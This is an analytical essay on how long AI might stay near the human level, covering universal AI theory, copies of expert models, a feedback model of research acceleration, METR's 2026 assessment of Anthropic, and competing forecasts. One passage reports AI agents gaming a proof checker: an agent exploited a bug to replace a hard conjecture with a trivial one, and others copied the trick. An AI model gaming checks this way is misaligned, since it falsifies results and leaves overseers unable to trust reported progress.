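
One reader of the post *How Smart Are Humans?* thought that AI research showed how far people are from any limit. A paper published in 2000 explained the benefits of ReLU, a simple mathematical function for neural networks. The field ignored the paper for about a decade, and ReLU became dominant only by 2015. The post's writer replied that a near-optimal AI would also miss things that look obvious in hindsight, because no mind has time to examine every idea closely. That is true, but an AI that could read every old paper and test thousands of neglected ideas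 would probably miss fewer.

Some outcomes are also hard to predict no matter how well someone reasons. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only twenty days. Sotala cites a list of professions in which experts do well, such as accounting and weather forecasting, and others in which they do badly, such as stockbroking and deciding on parole. He attributes much of the difference to feedback, since a weather forecaster can check each prediction soon afterward. In some other fields, even experienced people aren't much better than beginners. AI might do much better than people in those fields if it could get better feedback, but where the outcome depends mostly on chance, even the best possible judgment would help little.

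### The theoretical upper end

To describe how intelligent a machine could be in principle, Genewein and colleagues use a theory called universal AI. It gives any agent a single score across every task that a computer could simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V, added up over all tasks.

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect on a task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks count for more, so a task with a 10-bit description has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit description.

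Universal AI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every world that a computer could simulate as possible, and gives simpler worlds a higher probability. It updates these probabilities after each observation, then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It sometimes explores, because what it learns will be useful later. No computer can run universal AI exactly. Approximations improve with more computing power, but the most straightforward ones need enormously more of it for small gains.

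Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which proves that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with the example of coin tosses. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works for only one kind of coin. A more general rule, due to Laplace, gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so it can learn any coin's bias. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule learns only that a third of them are heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts the next toss. The ideal predictor inside universal AI would eventually learn any pattern that a computer program can generate. None of these methods can predict pure noise, but most of the world isn't pure noise, so some predictors are more general than others.

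This theory gives human intelligence no special place on the scale. But we can't use it to measure how far people are below the top, because nobody can compute the score. Any machine people can build will also be below the top. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine.

### What digital minds can do that brains can't

Running on computers gives AI several advantages that grow as hardware improves. Genewein and colleagues point out that a language model can already take in several books in seconds. With more computing power, an AI can think faster or follow many lines of thought at once, and its working memory can be far larger than a person's. It can move to a better computer or make exact copies of itself, including all its memories. The copies can share experiences directly, and identical copies can average the changes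 that learning makes to their networks.

Machines' ability to communicate quickly could also be a disadvantage. The AI researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, simple concepts because they can communicate only slowly and have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data might never need such concepts. Training on human text seems to give models many human concepts, but it may not teach them to form new ones.

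This is close to what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, one of seven possible obstacles between human-level AI and superintelligence. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without concepts such as calculus and gravitation. If they are right, individual AI systems might level off near the human level until they learned to form new concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world. The famous proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because AI can prove an old conjecture without inventing a concept as new as calculus once was.

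Another obstacle is that once AI is better than people at a task, developers may not be able to tell whether a new version is better still. In one case study, AI agents were working on hard mathematical conjectures when one of them found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Some other agents copied the trick, so the checker accepted more solutions even though the mathematics hadn't improved.

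The other five obstacles are a shortage of data, the cost of chips and energy, the possibility that neural networks aren't enough, the growing difficulty of research, and a deliberate slowdown. Genewein and colleagues leave open how large each obstacle is. They still think AI is unlikely to level off near the human level, at least when groups of AI systems are counted as well as individual ones.

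### A thousand copies of one expert

Suppose an AI system never thinks better than one human expert, but its owner can run 1,000 copies at 10 times human speed. Together, the copies do 10,000 hours of expert thinking every hour. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, if a copy that runs ten times as fast costs ten times as much, a company that can afford one copy at human speed today could afford all 1,000 fast copies in four years.

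How much the group achieves depends on the work. Take a project that would occupy one expert for ten years. It contains D years of thinking that different people could do at the same time, S years in which each step depends on the last, and W years of waiting for experiments. The group then needs

D/10,000 + S/10 + W years.

| Project | D | S | W | Time for the group | Times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
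| Checking old records | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 hours | 10,000 |
| One long chain of reasoning | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 year | 10 |
| Mixed research | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 years | 7.7 |
| Long field trials | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8.1 years | 1.2 |

Adding copies greatly speeds up the work on the records but barely speeds up the other projects. Even with a million copies, the mixed research would take 1.3 years. Running each copy faster would shorten the chain of reasoning, but the field trials would take at least eight years however fast the copies ran. The group could shorten the trials only by changing the experiments, for instance by running several at once if it had enough land and equipment.

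The formula also leaves out how well the copies work together. In a 1999 chess match, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. MIRI takes this as a sign that people combine their intelligence poorly, probably because speech is slow. AI copies could share much more information, but choosing a chess move may be hard to divide among them, however well they communicate.

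Copies can also try different approaches. If one expert has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem in a given time, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent experts solves it in that time is more than 99.99 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But identical copies may all make the same mistake, and the group needs a way to recognize the right answer. If no expert could ever find the solution alone, repeating the attempt won't help.

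The formula may understate the gain from speed, because faster thinkers would plan their work differently. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but their computers didn't speed up, progress might be 50 times as fast. The formula gives that result only if researchers now spend about 2 percent of their time waiting for computers. If they spend 20 percent, progress would be just under 5 times as fast. His guess is more plausible if faster researchers would switch to smaller experiments and think harder about each one, as he expected.

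So AI could keep achieving more for years after its quality of thought stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Matching 20,000 such experts would mean doing 200,000 years of expert work in one year. If the work divided perfectly, 20,000 copies of an AI running at ten times human speed could do it. That is twenty times as many copies as in the example, and if computing power grew tenfold a year, there would be enough to run them after about 16 months. The additional copies would make almost no difference on a problem that depends on one long chain of reasoning.

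## How AI's part in AI research changes the pace near the human level

Chess programs kept improving at about the same rate after they surpassed the people who wrote them, because playing better chess doesn't help a program write a better chess program. AI research could go differently, because once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each advance adds to the workforce that makes the next one.

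The human level would then matter because it is the level of the researchers and engineers, at a few companies, who now improve AI. This reason is unrelated to the design of brains or the quality of training data. Machines could match these people at their work while still being bad at other tasks, such as housework.

### AI-human parity in research

A company reaches AI-human parity in research when its AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought uses parity to mark the start of a software intelligence explosion, and adds that the humans in the comparison may not use AI developed after 2020.

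Because parity compares output, AI can reach it without matching researchers in every skill. Forethought expects AI at parity to be far ahead of people in numbers, speed and knowledge, but still behind them in learning from little data and in applying what it has learned to new situations. Parity would therefore come during the human-equivalent stage, and the length of that stage depends partly on how quickly AI improves after parity.

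Progress could speed up well before a machine surpasses every human, which is when Good's intelligence explosion starts. People and AI are good at different things, so Forethought guesses that at parity the two together would contribute perhaps ten times as much as people alone.

### A simple model of the feedback

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much a fixed stock of chips can do with it. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let Q be all the research effort so far, and suppose that, in suitable units,

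S = Q^r.

Each doubling of total effort (Q) then doubles the software (S) r times. To double S once, researchers have to multiply Q by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But if AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S, so it accumulates twice as fast during each doubling as during the one before. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

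The table applies this to a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r at 2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 41 months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this pattern hyperbolic growth, and point out that in finite systems, frictions usually bend such a curve into an S shape long before it becomes infinite. Nobody knows when that would happen in AI research.

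Doubling S doesn't double intelligence, but if each doubling adds the same amount of ability, as has been roughly true of benchmark scores, then the last column gives the time to cross a human range five doublings wide. The actual range, from parity to the best humans, could be narrower or wider.

The pace also depends on the starting speed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown at least threefold a year, doubling every 7.6 months or less. If AI made research ten times as fast at parity, the first doubling would take about three weeks. Even with r at 0.5, the first five doublings would take just under two years in total. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but doesn't guarantee a long stay near the human level.

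### Estimates of r and the need for computing power

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, so if the first takes 12 months, the first five take four years in total. The range runs from a rapid slowdown at the low end to strong acceleration at the high end.

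The range of estimates for r is wide because r is the ratio of two growth rates that are both hard to measure, those of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Suppose research effort has grown 2.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year, r is ln 3/ln 2.5, or 1.2. If it has grown sixfold, which is also among the published estimates, r is 2.0. Part of the past gain also came from better data, which may be harder to improve beyond human quality.

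The simple model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. Suppose labor and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power. If a company doubles its AI workforce without adding chips, its research effort rises by a factor of only 1.41. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 26 percent longer than the one before.

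This version is probably too pessimistic, because better software also lets experiments run on less compute. If the compute needed for every experiment halved each time S doubled, labor and experiments would grow together and the original formula would hold. The truth is likely between the two, depending on how many important experiments researchers can run at small scale.

Forethought describes another way computing power could hold AI back. Some new methods work better in larger training runs, but during a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips grows slowly by definition. If algorithms would improve half as fast without growth in training runs, r would be half as large as the estimates suggest. Forethought says this "could very plausibly block" an explosion. If the first doubling took 12 months, five doublings would take more than 15 years with r at 0.6, compared with four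 years with r at 1.2.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing in late October, and did the work of about 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

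On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

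Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that means 80 percent of the increase over the old pace, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

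Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would have been the most useful part of the assessment for estimating r.

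Mowshowitz says that adding unreleased internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. He says these later models don't fit the view that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which one could argue from the public models alone. The result surprised some well-informed people, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

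Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets a threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed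 from current models.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra explains that overall progress comes from better algorithms multiplied by larger training runs, and faster research improves only the algorithms.

If training runs grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective computing power grows twelvefold. At twice that pace, it would grow by a factor of 12², or 144, in a year. If training runs still grow fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 36-fold. Algorithmic progress would then be ln 36/ln 3, or about 3.3, times as fast, which is close to Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

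Progress in algorithms depends on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra estimates that labor has to speed up by four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

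By the same arithmetic, the next doubling of the pace would be much harder. For overall progress to reach four times its original pace, algorithms would have to improve 7.8 times as fast, and labor would have to be about 60 times as productive as it was without AI. That may still happen quickly, since a company can run many more copies of a better model. But the pace of progress grows much more slowly than the supply of AI labor, at least while experiments are scarce.

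Cotra's tenfold gain matches Forethought's guess for what people and AI would achieve together at parity. If both figures are right, Anthropic may already be close to parity. It seems more likely that at least one figure is wrong, because people still led most of the company's research in August 2026. A large gain from people and AI working together doesn't show that the AI could do as much alone.

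Kwa, a METR researcher, has estimated the speed-up from the roughly eightfold growth in Anthropic's code output. If coding once took half of researchers' time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding would at most double their code output. An eightfold rise means either that other work hasn't limited output so strictly or that the extra code is worth less. One commenter, describing similar changes at work, said that people could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

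### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind found much less acceleration in its own work. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

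A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes him as calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements are compatible if AI's contribution grew quickly in the autumn, or if AI mostly helped the lab finish and release models sooner. The measured index is better evidence than an interview remark for how fast AI is crossing the human range.

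The largest break is in OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to its pretraining loss, which falls seven times as fast after the break in February 2026. But the capability indices don't show that OpenAI's models are now getting more capable seven times as fast.

In a note of December 5, METR researchers suggested a possible explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models differ in how much they gain from writing more output tokens, such as when they reason at length before answering. A model could then be much better at predicting text without being equally far ahead on tests that allow long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note received less review than its usual reports.

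gw argues that the break came from a backlog of human work. If gw is right, AI doing research may have had little to do with it. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra or a related model came another five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put OpenAI's largest training runs at three to four months, so people had time to fix the company's earlier training problems and then scale up.

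### One jump or compounding growth

The overall frontier is moving only about twice as fast as it originally did, nostalgebraist points out. One would expect it to be moving four times as fast if OpenAI's doubling of pace in 2024 came from training models to reason and Anthropic's in late 2025 came from AI's help with research. The smaller speed-up fits the view that Anthropic adopted the same kind of training later than OpenAI, in which case the gain is over.

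METR's own comparison gives this some support. The estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. But METR also had internal evidence that nostalgebraist couldn't see, and judged from it that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration that continues today. For now, some further acceleration seems more likely than none, though the published numbers alone don't establish it.

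The human-equivalent stage will be much shorter if the pace of progress keeps rising than if it rises once and then holds steady. Suppose that, at the old pace, AI would need another 14 years to match the best people at the intellectual tasks where it is weakest. If progress stays at twice the old pace, it will take seven years. If the pace is twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third, it will take three.

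### Forecasts of a short stage

Several forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027. His forecast is therefore a date for the end of the human-equivalent stage, which would last for months or a few years after AI equals the best AI researchers.

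Patel cites METR's assessment along with the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26 percent of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. The spending shows how much researchers use AI, but it doesn't measure how much they benefit from it.

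Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where in about two years AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous problems. Toby Ord, a philosopher, has objected that AI proves theorems but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that work. He thinks a persistent researcher who can connect known ideas could find many such methods. He cites his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

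The analogy works well for finding ideas but less well for checking them. A computer can verify a proof with little computation, while testing an idea for training AI may need an expensive training run, and a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. AI systems were also still poor at designing informative experiments in autumn 2026. Patel's forecast therefore depends on AI becoming better at choosing experiments, or on small experiments being informative enough that AI can rely on trying many of them.

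Cotra extrapolates to an even earlier date, writing that if the acceleration compounds, the naive result is superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads. He projected that AI would lead most of the research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These projections assume that the remaining research tasks will be no harder to automate than earlier ones.

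The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, separates two milestones: a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which can do all white-collar work. The time between them is roughly how much longer the human-equivalent stage in intellectual work lasts after AI passes the best researchers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team's forecast timelines have become dramatically shorter. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, disagreeing with the team, which evidently thinks it more likely than not.

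Mowshowitz agrees that the second milestone would follow the first quickly, so both forecasts imply that the human-level stage would end within months or a few years of parity. But he warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates, as in the simple model.

### Reasons to expect a longer stage

In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam asked, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" METR's results two months later showed a faster pace, but an explosion requires the pace to keep rising. If the pace stays at about twice the old one, AI will take years to pass the best humans in fields where it is still well behind, and more than a decade in any field that would have taken several decades at the old pace.

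Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues that when AI automates some tasks, the work left to people limits the overall speed. If AI makes 90 percent of a project instantaneous and the other 10 percent takes people as long as before, the project goes only ten times as fast. If AI instantly did only the 26 percent of research that Claude led at Anthropic, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

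Narayanan's bottleneck argument is a good reason to expect a long approach to parity, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress afterward, because at parity, by definition, AI working alone can do as much as people working alone. The effect of the last bottlenecks can also disappear suddenly. If the human share of the work falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 100-fold. The argument could therefore mean years or decades near the human level, followed by a rapid finish.

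Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarize this as the view that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt. This view is partly about how people adopt AI. An office could take decades to reorganize around an AI that surpassed its staff in an afternoon, so slow adoption doesn't by itself mean that AI stays near the human level for long.

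The philosopher David Thorstad questioned this growth in a 2024 paper, and Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the simple model, this means that r may fall as research advances. If r starts at 2 and drops to 1.5, 1, 0.75 and then 0.5 over successive doublings, with each value setting the length of the next doubling, the doublings take roughly 12, 8.5, 6.7, 6.7, 8.5 and 17 months. Progress speeds up and then slows, but it doesn't stop.

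A falling r would make the human-equivalent stage last for decades only if most of the decline came before AI passed the best humans. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that growth can accelerate forever, but the stage would be short if growth accelerated for just a few more doublings. In fields where AI is already close to the best people, growth at its present pace would be enough.

### Fields outside AI research

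An intelligence explosion inside a data center wouldn't immediately make AI good at every job. Forethought expects AI to come out of one with a much better way of learning but without data on most real-world work. It could then be superhuman at research but still within or below the human range as a factory manager or an insurance adjuster.

Forethought thinks this period would be short. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. By then it should need no more data than a person does. Forethought expects that learning methods developed on digital tasks would carry over to other work, much as people now study string theory with an ability to learn that evolved among hunters. It guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year.

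Companies might refuse to give AI developers the data that gives them an advantage, as many do today. Forethought expects developers to offer them a high price, or a system that no competitor can use, but acknowledges that distrust, employee resistance and slow management could still hinder these deals. Where a job is particular to one person or workplace, AI would have to learn it by following a worker around like an apprentice. These delays could add years to the time AI needs to learn some occupations, even if it had surpassed the best researchers within months.

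### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies are also discussing whether to slow progress themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. He has proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the proposal would have each company commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

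A limit on loss alone might not hold AI near the human level for long. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has already made one model much more capable than another with about the same loss. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that, while waiting for the limit to rise, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning and find better training methods. Progress could be faster than before once the limit rose. To lengthen the human-equivalent stage by much, companies would have to limit the capabilities of finished models or the use of AI in research.
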